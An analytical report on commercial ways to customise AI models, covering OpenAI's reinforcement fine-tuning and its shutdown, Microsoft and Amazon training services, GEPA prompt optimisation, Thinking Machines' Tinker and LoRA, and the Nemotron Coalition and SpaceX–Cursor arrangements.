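1. The customer writes a grader, which turns each response into a number. It can compare text exactly, ask another model for a score, or combine several checks.
2. The customer uploads training prompts and a separate validation set, with any reference answers the grader needs.
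3. OpenAI's servers sample several responses to each prompt and run the grader on them.
4. The servers apply a policy-gradient update and continue with the changed model.
5. At intervals, the servers test the model on the validation set and save a checkpoint. OpenAI keeps the three with the highest average reward.
6. The customer chooses a checkpoint and uses it through the ordinary API.

This is on-policy training, although the customer never holds the weights.

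The guide's example is a model that answers security questions about a fictional company, Copernicus, using its written policy. Each response contains a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. An exact comparison gives the verdict 1 or 0, GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the two count equally:

R = 0.5 · verdict + 0.5 · explanation

The policy covers encryption of stored data but doesn't mention data in transit, so the right verdict on data in transit is "needs review". Suppose the model gives three responses:

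| Response | Verdict | Explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Needs review", with a correct explanation | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "Needs review", but the explanation denies that the data is encrypted | 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| "Yes", with an assurance that the data is encrypted | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The average reward is 0.58, so the false assurance has an advantage of −0.33 and becomes less likely. If the customer had used only the explanation score, the average would have been 0.5 and the false assurance would have had an advantage of zero, so training would not have discouraged it. The customer therefore influences what the model learns mainly by designing the grader.

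### What customers reported

When OpenAI opened RFT to customers in May 2025, it published several results:

- Accordance, which makes tax software, improved accuracy on tax analysis by 39%.
- Harvey improved its score for finding citations in legal documents by 20%. The tuned model matched the larger GPT-4o and ran faster.
- SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, raised its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 86% to 90%.
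- Milo, a scheduling company, gained 25 percentage points on its most complex tasks.

These tasks have answers that a grader can check fairly easily. OpenAI chose the examples, and the customers used their own tests, so the figures show what successful projects achieved but not how often projects succeeded. Harvey's result also concerns a narrower skill than those needed for the long legal assignments that Harvey later used to train Tenet.

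Microsoft (2026), which sells RFT on OpenAI models through its cloud, recommends it for tasks whose results can be clearly scored, including choosing the right tool and parameters. Microsoft also suggests combining an exact check of the answer with a model-based grade of the reasoning.

### What customers cannot control

OpenAI's guide lists only one model for RFT, o4-mini. Customers can set some options, such as how much the model reasons, and can pause a job to test a checkpoint. They can also read sample responses and average rewards. But they cannot write their own loss function or replace the training software, so they could not, for example, stop dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as Cursor did.

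OpenAI also runs safety checks on the tuned models. When a customer pauses training, OpenAI screens the saved model for safety before the customer can use it. A developer who trains downloaded weights can use the resulting model without this screening.

For a company building agents, the main limit is tool use. Customers can specify which tools are available for each task and reward o4-mini for the calls it makes. The guide does not describe running the tools and returning their results during a rollout. A grader can check whether a search query looks sensible, but the model doesn't learn what to do when the search finds nothing. Composer and Tenet learned from rollouts in which each tool result affected the next action.

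Closed weights did not require OpenAI to limit its self-serve product to one older model, because Microsoft offers "agentic" RFT with GPT-5, in which the model calls tools while it reasons. According to Microsoft (2026), this service left preview in May 2026 with contractual guarantees, though customers need approval to use it.

### The closure

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining organisations can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

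RFT ended more than ten weeks before the platform's final date. OpenAI had already scheduled o4-mini, the only model that supported RFT, to shut down on 23 October 2026 along with its tuned versions, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Customers could no longer train or run the model after that.

If a customer uses supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day, the tuned model will run for eight days, until GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January. OpenAI announced that shutdown only three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that OpenAI will not add new models to the fine-tuning platform, so customers who switch to Luna will have to rely on prompts. Customers who move to another service can rewrite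 their graders for it but cannot take their tuned weights.

### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI told customers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." Many customers had tuned models to produce a particular style or format, and better instruction-following would make much of that tuning unnecessary.

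It is less clear that this applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to make better decisions on a difficult task. OpenAI has listed other benefits of fine-tuning. A tuned model can learn from more examples than fit in one request, and a small tuned model can replace a more expensive one. Shorter prompts also save money. A company that removes 3,000 tokens of examples from each of a million requests processes three billion fewer tokens.

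Outside observers have suggested other motives. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that OpenAI was short of chips. Another, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought it might be saving money. Neither offered evidence. Sawers reports that Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, argued that fine-tuning works but requires too much time and money from vendors and customers compared with good prompts and tools.

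Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI, argued that a few companies such as Cursor are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the harness. Microsoft's behaviour fits this account. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reported that "hundreds of customers" had processed trillions of tokens with tuned versions of those two models. OpenAI had counted thousands of organisations training models through its API in the first months after it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in 2023. The figures measure different things, but they are consistent with a market of many casual users and fewer heavy ones. In such a market, OpenAI could lose interest in the casual users while Microsoft still profits from the heavy ones.

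### The same models at Microsoft

Microsoft's schedule from June 2026 gives existing customers much longer:

| Base model | Tuned versions end at OpenAI | Training at Microsoft continues until at least | Tuned versions end at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
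| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

Under this schedule, Microsoft runs tuned versions for a year after it retires the ordinary model, whereas OpenAI ends both together. The lifetime of a tuned closed model therefore depends partly on its operator's policy. A customer can also reduce the risk by choosing a provider with a longer commitment. This helps only if the customer chooses before training, because the extended training dates apply to Microsoft's existing customers and a customer who tuned a model at OpenAI has no weights to move.

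### What other owners offer

According to Sawers, Google and Anthropic still offered fine-tuning to business customers in May 2026, Google for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform and Anthropic for Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Sawers does not say which Gemini or Claude models customers could fine-tune, and fine-tuning often covers only older or smaller ones. When Amazon introduced Claude fine-tuning in 2024, it was for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family.

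OpenAI has also trained models for individual customers. For Harvey, it added about 10 billion tokens of case law to a model, and in a test lawyers preferred the result to GPT-4 97% of the time. This was probably the legal model that Harvey later dropped when general models overtook it. OpenAI's closure notice covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so it does not rule out further private projects. However, a company has to negotiate such a project and depends on OpenAI's staff to repeat the work.

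Microsoft is moving in the other direction with its own MAI models. It introduced a private preview in which its engineers help customers run reinforcement learning on their own data, inside the boundary their compliance rules require (Microsoft, *Frontier Tuning*, 2026). In November, it added a public preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the chips (Brady, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

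Microsoft AI's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* gives results from four named customers:

- **Optimizely** tuned an MAI model to write code for A/B tests. Its score on the company's test rose from 66.1 to 83.6, higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's, at about a fifteenth of the cost per successful result.
- **AT&T** tuned MAI Code 2 Flash for standard analysis of its 5G network. It outperformed GPT-6.1 Sol and cost a fiftieth as much.
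- **Alaska Airlines** reached 91% accuracy in classifying aircraft reports, also better than GPT-6.1 Sol.
- **Woven by Toyota** tuned a model on its past corrections to automotive software. Among the fixes by leading models that had needed human rework, the tuned model produced a ready-to-use fix 44% of the time.

Optimizely's result is the most informative because it gives scores before and after tuning. AT&T's saving doesn't show what training added, because the untuned Flash model may already have been much cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol. Woven by Toyota tested its model on cases where the others had failed. A fair comparison would also include how often its model failed where the others succeeded.

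Microsoft AI also advertises "MAI Licensed Weights", offered initially through direct projects with its staff. The advertisement gives no terms for this private licence, so it is unclear whether customers may run the weights outside Microsoft's cloud or keep them when the contract ends.

### Nova Forge

OpenAI's service starts with a finished model. Nova Forge, which Amazon calls "open training", lets customers add their data much earlier. They can start from a checkpoint taken at the end of pre-training, in the middle of later training or after post-training. Amazon launched the service in December 2025, and CNBC reported a price of $100,000 a year.

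Training a finished model on billions of tokens of company documents can damage its ability to follow instructions and use tools. A customer who starts from an earlier checkpoint can teach the specialist material first and the assistant behaviour afterwards, but has to do more of the post-training.

Nova Forge also lets customers mix their own text with data that Amazon selected for Nova. If a company has D tokens of its own and wants them to make up a share s of the mixture, it needs this much other data:

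D · (1 − s) / s

A company with 10 billion tokens of its own data needs another 30 billion tokens of general text if its data is to make up 25% of the training mix. Thomson Reuters had to assemble its general text itself, whereas Nova Forge customers get data close to what the model was originally trained on.

For reinforcement learning, customers can connect reward functions that run in their own environment. They can also manage multi-turn rollouts with their own software, an option that is not in OpenAI's guide for o4-mini. For instance, a drug company could score proposed molecules with its own simulator and return the result to the model for another attempt.

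Amazon named Reddit, Sony, Booking.com and the drug developer Nimbus Therapeutics among the first users. Reddit said it was replacing several moderation models with a single, more accurate Nova model. This use is plausible because moderation depends on a large private archive and on rules that differ between communities. However, a customer's statement at a product launch is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much early access to training contributed compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

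Nova Forge customers own their data and can decide how to train, but the finished model stays on AWS. If Amazon raised its prices or stopped developing Nova, customers could not move the weights to another cloud. They would have to repeat the training on a different model, without Amazon's data. Amazon's Ergo now gives them an open-weight alternative, at least for coding, and the models they train on it will not depend on AWS keeping a service open.

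### Improving a closed model without training

Customers who cannot train a closed model can still put instructions and examples in its context, retrieve relevant documents for it, and give it tools to search, calculate or test its work. At C3 AI, agents and tools helped far more than retrieval alone.

These improvements are easier to transfer to a new model than changes to the weights. A company can reuse its document index and most of its tools, though it may have to rewrite the prompts. But the model has to process the instructions again for each request, which adds cost and delay. Instructions also cannot make the model reliable at something it rarely does correctly.

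Software can now do much of the prompt writing. Brady describes Microsoft's Agent Optimizer, which proposes and tests changes based on recurring failures in an agent's records. It can also look for cheaper configurations that still meet the customer's quality standard. The developer compares the new version with the current one and decides whether to release it.

### Prompt optimisation against reinforcement learning

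The best-known test of how far this can go is *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a program that improves prompts by trial and error:

1. It runs the current prompts on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and results, along with any written feedback.
2. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
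3. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.
4. GEPA picks another prompt from the pool and repeats the process.

GEPA can keep a prompt even when another has a higher average score. Suppose one prompt solves tasks 1 and 2 and another solves only task 3. GEPA keeps both, because the second may contain a useful rule that the first lacks, and later prompts can combine the two.

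Reinforcement learning usually reduces a long attempt to one number. In GEPA, a model can identify that a search failed because the query left out a person's name, and add an instruction about names after that one failure. A policy gradient method might need many attempts to learn the same rule.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task, while GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer.

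| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, using an outside model without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Average | 48.8 | 51.1 | 61.3 |

GEPA also raised the average score for GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, from 52.7 to 67.0. It works through an ordinary text API, so a customer could get this gain without access to the weights.

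The averages overstate the general advantage of prompting. GRPO improved the average by only 2.3 points, a weak result for reinforcement learning, and GEPA's largest advantages came on two document-search tasks, where a prompt can explain what each search should look for. On IFBench, where such advice is less useful, GEPA improved the original score by 1.7 points. The training budget was also tiny compared with that of Microsoft AI's production run. The experiment therefore shows that prompt optimisation can learn more than reinforcement learning from a limited number of attempts, but not that it would still be ahead after training on Cursor's scale.

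A revised version of the paper added two tasks, and GEPA's average advantage over GRPO fell from 10% to 6%. Its largest advantage remained about 20%.

Later work suggests combining the two methods. *Multi-module GRPO* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with GEPA, adapts GRPO to programs that call a model several times with different prompts. Optimising the prompts first and then training the weights improved accuracy across classification, document search and private delegation by 11% over the original model and by 5% over prompt optimisation alone. About half of the total gain therefore came from prompt optimisation, which a customer can do with only text access. The rest required updating the weights, which such a customer cannot do.

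## Tinker: training open-weight models through an interface

Tinker lets a company train a model by reinforcement learning without running the model on its own hardware. Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, makes the service and opened it to everyone in December 2025.

### How Tinker divides the work

The customer writes the training program, which makes four main calls to Tinker's servers:

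- `sample` generates rollouts from a snapshot of the model and returns the log-probability of each token.
- `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of text (the forward pass) and computes the gradient (the backward pass). The weights do not change yet.
- `optim_step` runs the optimiser, the procedure that turns the gradient into a change in the weights.
- `save_state` stores the weights and the optimiser's records, so that training can resume later.

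One on-policy update, simplified from a tutorial by Thinking Machines, looks like this:

```
sampler = snapshot(current_weights)               # Tinker
batch = []
for task in next_tasks():                         # customer
    rollouts = sampler.sample(task, attempts=8)   # Tinker
    rewards = [grade(task, r) for r in rollouts]  # customer
    if all_equal(rewards): continue               # nothing to learn
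    for r, reward in zip(rollouts, rewards):
        advantage = reward - mean(rewards)        # customer
        batch.add(r.tokens, r.logprobs, advantage)
forward_backward(batch, loss="importance_sampling")   # Tinker
optim_step(learning_rate)                             # Tinker
```

With OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplied the tasks and the `grade` function, and OpenAI controlled the rest of this loop. A Tinker customer can rewrite any line marked "customer". For instance, this loop omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, as Cursor did. The customer's program can also run tools between calls to `sample`, so rollouts can include real tool results. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that Tinker leaves users about 90% of the algorithmic control and removes about 90% of the infrastructure work, VentureBeat reported.

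Thinking Machines provides ready-made loss functions, including GSPO, and lets customers write their own. A custom loss L can use the log-probability pₜ of each token, and the chain rule splits its gradient for any weight w into two factors:

∂L/∂w = Σₜ (∂L/∂pₜ) · (∂pₜ/∂w)

According to Fireworks, whose rival service uses Tinker's client software, the servers and the customer's computer split this calculation. The servers run the forward pass and send the log-probabilities to the customer's computer, which calculates the first factor and sends it back. The servers then complete the backward pass. For a rollout of 4,000 tokens, this means sending about 4,000 numbers in each direction, however large the model is.

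The same design rules out the penalty on individual weights that Luo and colleagues used to reduce forgetting. It also rules out the extra layers and modified number format that Cursor used for Composer.

### Why many customers can share one model

LoRA, the only kind of training Tinker offers, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each frozen weight matrix W that it adapts:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

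Here r is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling number. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training changes 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in W.

Because W never changes, every customer can use the same copy. At two bytes per number, W takes 33.6 megabytes and each adapter takes 0.26. Ten customers therefore need about 36 megabytes for this matrix, compared with 336 if each had a separate copy. The saving is larger in training, because the software stores gradients and optimiser records only for the numbers it trains. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as sampling from the same model, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than sampling does.

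Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that customers share a pool of machines that holds one base model. The pool repeats a fixed cycle of gradient calculations and updates. Each cycle can include batches for several customers' adapters, so the pool doesn't sit idle when one customer sends a small batch or pauses while its graders run. The drawback is that a small batch takes as long as a large one. A program that waits for `forward_backward` to finish before calling `optim_step` uses three cycles per update, whereas sending both requests together uses one.

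### Where LoRA matches full training

Sharing would not be worthwhile if adapters learned much less than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512. It searched for the best learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning.

LoRA learned as well as full training in supervised fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It also did so in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes the second result to how little information each reward carries. If each attempt supplies one bit (right or wrong), 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to store that information.

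A finer reward makes little difference, since a rubric score from 0 to 50 has 51 possible values and carries at most about six bits. But in on-policy distillation the teacher scores every token, so the argument doesn't show that a very small adapter would be enough.

LoRA fell short in three situations:

- **Large datasets.** Learning slowed once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold.
- **Large batches.** LoRA lost more than full training did as batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods worked best with small batches, which suit Tinker's shared pools anyway.
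- **Adapters on the attention layers only.** Attention layers let a model combine information from different tokens, and many developers used to adapt only these. Adapting the other large layers worked better with about the same number of trained weights.

The first limit helps explain why Thomson Reuters' model learned less about the law when the company used LoRA for continued pre-training. Each token of text typically carries about one bit of information that the model could not predict, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per weight. By that estimate, memorising the 200 billion tokens the company eventually used would take 100 billion trainable weights. This is an upper bound, because a model doesn't need to memorise its training text, but a rank-256 adapter covering every layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama has only 0.7 billion trainable weights.

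Later tests mostly agree. On a task of writing clinical notes, Baseten (2025) found that adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above still matched full training. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* confirmed the main results for small datasets on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. It also confirmed that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full training, so a developer who reuses the full-training rate could wrongly conclude that LoRA learns poorly. The rank-1 result is less secure, because it held only partially when Hugging Face tried it on SmolLM3, another small model, according to The Kaitchup's *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*.

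The original reinforcement-learning experiments also used models with 8 billion parameters and short problems with checkable answers. Harvey's Tenet shows that LoRA can improve a far larger model on long assignments, but it doesn't show whether full training would have improved it more.

### Models and prices

In November 2026, Tinker offered models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as its own Inkling family. Only two of them, both small Qwen models, were base versions without post-training. These are some of the rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, in dollars per million tokens:

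| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Reading a prompt | Sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 1.65 | 7.50 | 6.60 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 1.87 | 4.68 | 5.61 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 |

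A run of 100 updates, each on 64 tasks with eight attempts per task, would cost about $600 with Inkling 2 Small and $13,600 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This assumes that each attempt has a 1,000-token prompt and a 4,000-token answer, and that training covers both.

Agents cost more because the model has to read its growing history again at every turn. Fireworks gives a formula for the tokens Tinker bills in this way:

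T · P + Δ · T(T − 1) / 2

T is the number of turns, P the length of the first prompt and Δ the number of tokens that each turn adds. With 249 turns, a 5,000-token prompt and 500 tokens per turn, one rollout requires reading 16.7 million tokens, although the final history is only 129,000 tokens long. That costs $5.00 at Inkling 2 Small's full rate. Fireworks, a competitor of Tinker that charges by the hour for dedicated chips, leaves out Tinker's discount for recently processed text. If the discount applies to all the repeated text, the cost falls to $0.54. Either way, one long rollout costs far more than one of the short attempts above, so the price list alone is a poor guide to the cost of training an agent.

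The company released Inkling, the first of its own models, in July 2026. Willison notes that the company presented it as "a good open-weights base for customization" and acknowledged that it was not the strongest model available. Inkling's last training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a version with about a quarter of the weights and similar performance. The newest model, Inkling 2 Mini, has 26.4 billion weights and can run on an Apple computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*.

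The company's own models are also cheaper for customers to train. Inkling 2 Small and Qwen3.5-397B activate the same number of weights per token, but training Qwen costs more than four times as much. The price list doesn't show whether Inkling is cheaper to run or whether the company accepts a lower margin on it.

### What customers have achieved

Thinking Machines publishes results from Tinker customers, including these scores before and after training:

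| Customer | Base model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | Qwen3-4B | Questions that need several web pages | 50.0% | 83.9% |
| AfterQuery | gpt-oss-20b | Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| Mercor | Nemotron 3 Ultra | APEX-Agents, professional assignments | 11.5% | 22.9% |
| Architect Labs | Kimi K2.5 | Code for chip design | 48.4% | 54.5% |

A seller chose to advertise these successes, but some of them are informative. Exa's 4-billion-weight model did better than a 235-billion-weight Qwen model without further training, which scored 77.4% with the same search tools. After 60 updates on 1,240 training tasks, Mercor's model fully solved 110 of 480 held-out tasks, up from 55. That gain is too large to be chance, although Mercor sells training tasks and benefits from showing that they work.

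In AfterQuery's result, supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts raised the score from 3.1% to 13.5%, and reinforcement learning added another 3.5 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which needs only a service that accepts uploaded training data.

The largest model improved least in the table. The tests differ too much for a proper comparison, but a strong general model may already have had more of the skills each customer wanted. Architect Labs' gain of 6.1 points is about 12 more problems out of 198, enough to match Claude Opus 4.6. The hedge fund Bridgewater reports that its tuned Qwen model classified financial documents with 84.7% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of GPT-5.5, which scored 78.2%. There is no score for the Qwen model before tuning, so it is unclear how much of that advantage came from the training.

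### Leaving with the trained model

Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how customers export their weights. They can keep the adapter, which is megabytes in size, separate and attach it to a copy of the base model that also serves other adapters. They can also merge the adapter into the base weights using the LoRA formula, which produces a standalone model. The download function doesn't export the optimiser state, so customers who continue training elsewhere have to reinitialise it.

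Many customers will need to export their models, because Tinker is mainly for training. Thinking Machines offers a separate service for running models, but in November it was still in beta and covered only three Inkling models.

The right to download an adapter is valuable only because the base model is public. Thinking Machines removed Kimi K2.5 from Tinker on 12 July 2026, less than two months after Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base. A customer with a K2.5 adapter could still download K2.5 from Moonshot and keep using the tuned model. A model tuned at OpenAI stops working when OpenAI shuts down its base model.

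Open-weight base models also let customers divide post-training work between suppliers. Sail's *RL fine-tuning with Tinker* shows how to train a Kimi K2.6 adapter on Tinker while Sail's servers generate all the rollouts. Sail doesn't need Thinking Machines' permission to run the model, because anyone can download K2.6's weights.

Rival services have also made the training program easier to move. Baseten uses the same `forward_backward` call and many of the same loss functions, though it restricts them for some models. Together AI's *RL Training* describes separate requests for the forward pass, backward pass, optimiser step and transfer of new weights to the sampler. Fireworks keeps the trainer and sampling servers separate, so customers have to refresh the sampler themselves before collecting new rollouts. But it can train all the weights, which Thomson Reuters' merging method requires.

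### Could a closed laboratory offer this?

Thinking Machines has already let customers train a model on Tinker while its weights were closed, though only for a short time after it introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) scheduled the release of the weights for the following week, after outside safety tests, and said that customers could download their checkpoints only then. In the meantime, they had the usual control over training. Microsoft's Programmed Training preview is further evidence that the interface doesn't depend on open weights.

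A closed laboratory that offered an interface like Tinker would risk having its model copied. Tinker returns the model's log-probabilities for text that the customer supplies, and a competitor could use these to train its own model by on-policy distillation. The basic reinforcement-learning loss in Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* requires the sampled tokens, their log-probabilities and the advantages. To reduce the risk, the laboratory could keep the log-probabilities on its servers and ask the customer only for advantages. Customers would still control the tasks, tools and rewards, but they could not write their own loss functions or easily check for differences between the sampler and the trainer.

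Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts that fine-tuning access allows more serious misuse than ordinary API access does. It argues that the risk is still lower than with published weights, because the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and withdraw access. But monitoring is harder than with OpenAI's service. OpenAI could read the customer's grader, while the operator of a training interface sees the rollouts and a list of advantages and has to infer what the customer is rewarding.

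The commercial deterrents may be stronger. OpenAI or Anthropic would be helping a rival if it let Cursor train the lab's best model this way. Either company could forbid competing uses by contract, but it would then turn away some of the customers with the most reason to train.

Sharing also works best when many customers train on the same base model. A laboratory that replaces its models every few months would have to keep chips assigned to the old ones or make its customers repeat their training. Thinking Machines retires models quickly too, but its customers can use the open base models elsewhere. A closed laboratory would probably have to promise to support each model for a long time to attract the same customers.

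## Joint pre-training: the Nemotron Coalition, and SpaceX with Cursor

A company that tunes a finished model has to accept its size, its design and the text it learned from. To influence those, it has to take part in pre-training, which few companies can afford alone. Two arrangements from 2026 show how companies can share the work. In the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies is helping the chip maker Nvidia build an open model. SpaceX and Cursor trained a closed model, Grok 4.5, together and then became one company. Cursor joined both arrangements within five weeks and contributed very different things to each.

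### How the coalition divides the work

Nvidia announced the coalition on 16 March 2026. NVIDIA (2026) lists eight founding members and what it expects from them:

| Member | Main business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Language models, from France | Builds the first base model with Nvidia |
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Expertise in models that handle images as well as text |
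| Cursor | AI code editor | Requirements from real use, evaluation datasets |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Expertise in tool use and long tasks, a harness for the models |
| Perplexity | AI search | Expertise in model development |
| Reflection AI | Open models, from the United States | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Language and voice models, from India | Expertise in local languages |
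| Thinking Machines Lab | The Tinker training service | Collaboration on data |

Only Mistral and Nvidia build the base model, which they train on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing service. The other members support post-training and later development. Nvidia said only that members "may contribute" their expertise, and some of the promises are too vague to check, though Cursor's is among the more concrete.

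Nvidia has not published how the costs are split. It probably bears most of them because the training runs on its own cloud, at least by using chips it could have rented out. It is unclear whether Mistral pays for part of the computing, receives a fee or gets a base model in return for its work. The other members seem more like advisers to a company that has agreed to pay for pre-training than partners sharing the cost.

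Nvidia promised to release the resulting model openly and to build Nemotron 4, its next model family, on it. The release might resemble that of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a recent model with 74 billion weights. Unsloth's repackaged copy of that model, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, lists a permissive licence called OpenMDW and names Nvidia's pre-training and post-training datasets. If Nemotron 4 comes with similar data, any developer could mix some of it into continued pre-training to limit forgetting, an advantage that Amazon charges Nova Forge customers for.

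### Nemotron 4 and Huang's departure

Nvidia had not released any Nemotron 4 model by early December 2026. On 1 December, it announced that Nemotron 4 Super would come first, in early 2027, at least nine months after the coalition began. The model is meant for agents that write code and do office work, and Nvidia says a new architecture lets it generate tokens five times as fast. *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026) gives the figure as "up to" five times. Nvidia also plans an Ultra version for harder tasks and a Lightning version for routine, low-cost ones. Outside developers cannot test the speed on their own work until they have the weights.

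The coalition has also grown. 杨 says the partners include Mistral, Perplexity, the data company Databricks, and the security companies CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode. The list is not exhaustive, so Cursor's absence does not show that it has left.

Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder and chief executive who launched the coalition, resigned on 12 November. Nvidia appointed its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive, and the board said it expected the product roadmap to continue "without interruption". The Nemotron 4 announcement came 19 days after Huang resigned and included new partners, so his departure has had no visible effect on the project so far.

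The effect could still come later. The analyst Nick Patience expected little short-term change for customers, but he described Huang as Nvidia's "ecosystem dealmaker" and doubted that a finance chief could easily take over that role. The coalition is one such ecosystem deal, and it depends on Nvidia's willingness to keep paying for models it gives away. A permanent chief executive may judge that spending differently.

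### What Nvidia and the members gain

Nvidia makes its money from chips. A good free model encourages more companies to train and run AI themselves, and many of them will buy or rent Nvidia's chips to do so. Lambert (2026) describes this strategy in *Podcast #21* as trying to "commoditize" open models. The strategy also makes Nvidia less dependent on a few large customers, some of which, such as Google and Amazon, design their own chips.

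The members' gain is harder to identify, because everyone will be able to download the same weights. Any advantage has to come from what happens before the release. The most valuable advantage is probably influence over which tests the developers use. Developers choose training data and settings partly by how well small trial models do on these tests, so a member whose tests they use should get a model that suits its product better.

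When Cursor chose a base for Composer 2, it measured how well several open models predicted its private code, but it could only choose among finished models. In the coalition, it can supply similar tests while Nvidia and Mistral can still change the training data. Members may also learn early what the model will be like, so they can prepare their tasks and tools for it. However, Nvidia's March announcement did not promise them early access to the weights.

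Such an arrangement encourages free-riding. Suppose one member spends $2 million on an evaluation dataset, and the improved model is worth $5 million each to itself and nine other companies. The member gains $3 million, while each of the other nine gains $5 million without contributing. Contributing is still worthwhile if the improvement would not have happened otherwise, but less so if some of the nine are competitors, because a tool that improves everyone's product equally gives none of them an advantage.

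A company in this position has good reason to share its tests and requirements but keep its most valuable training data. Cursor appears to have done this. It offered evaluation datasets to the coalition and put trillions of tokens of its own data into a closed model with SpaceX.

### From rented chips to a $60 billion option

Cursor said it was working with SpaceX because it was short of computing power. Each increase in computing power had given it a better Composer model, it wrote in April 2026, but it was now "bottlenecked by compute". SpaceX had plenty through its February merger with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owns the Colossus data centres and makes the Grok models. The combined AI business now calls itself SpaceXAI.

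Cursor's relationship with SpaceX began with access to chips. In mid-April, Business Insider reported that Cursor would get tens of thousands of them to train Composer 2.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). On 21 April, the companies announced a much larger agreement, under which SpaceX would supply computing power and develop models with Cursor. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reports that SpaceX also gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or it could pay $10 billion for the joint work.

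SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes the $10 billion as a $1.5 billion termination fee plus an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee". SpaceX would have owed Cursor both fees if it had given up the option, or if Cursor had ended the agreement because SpaceX seriously breached it.

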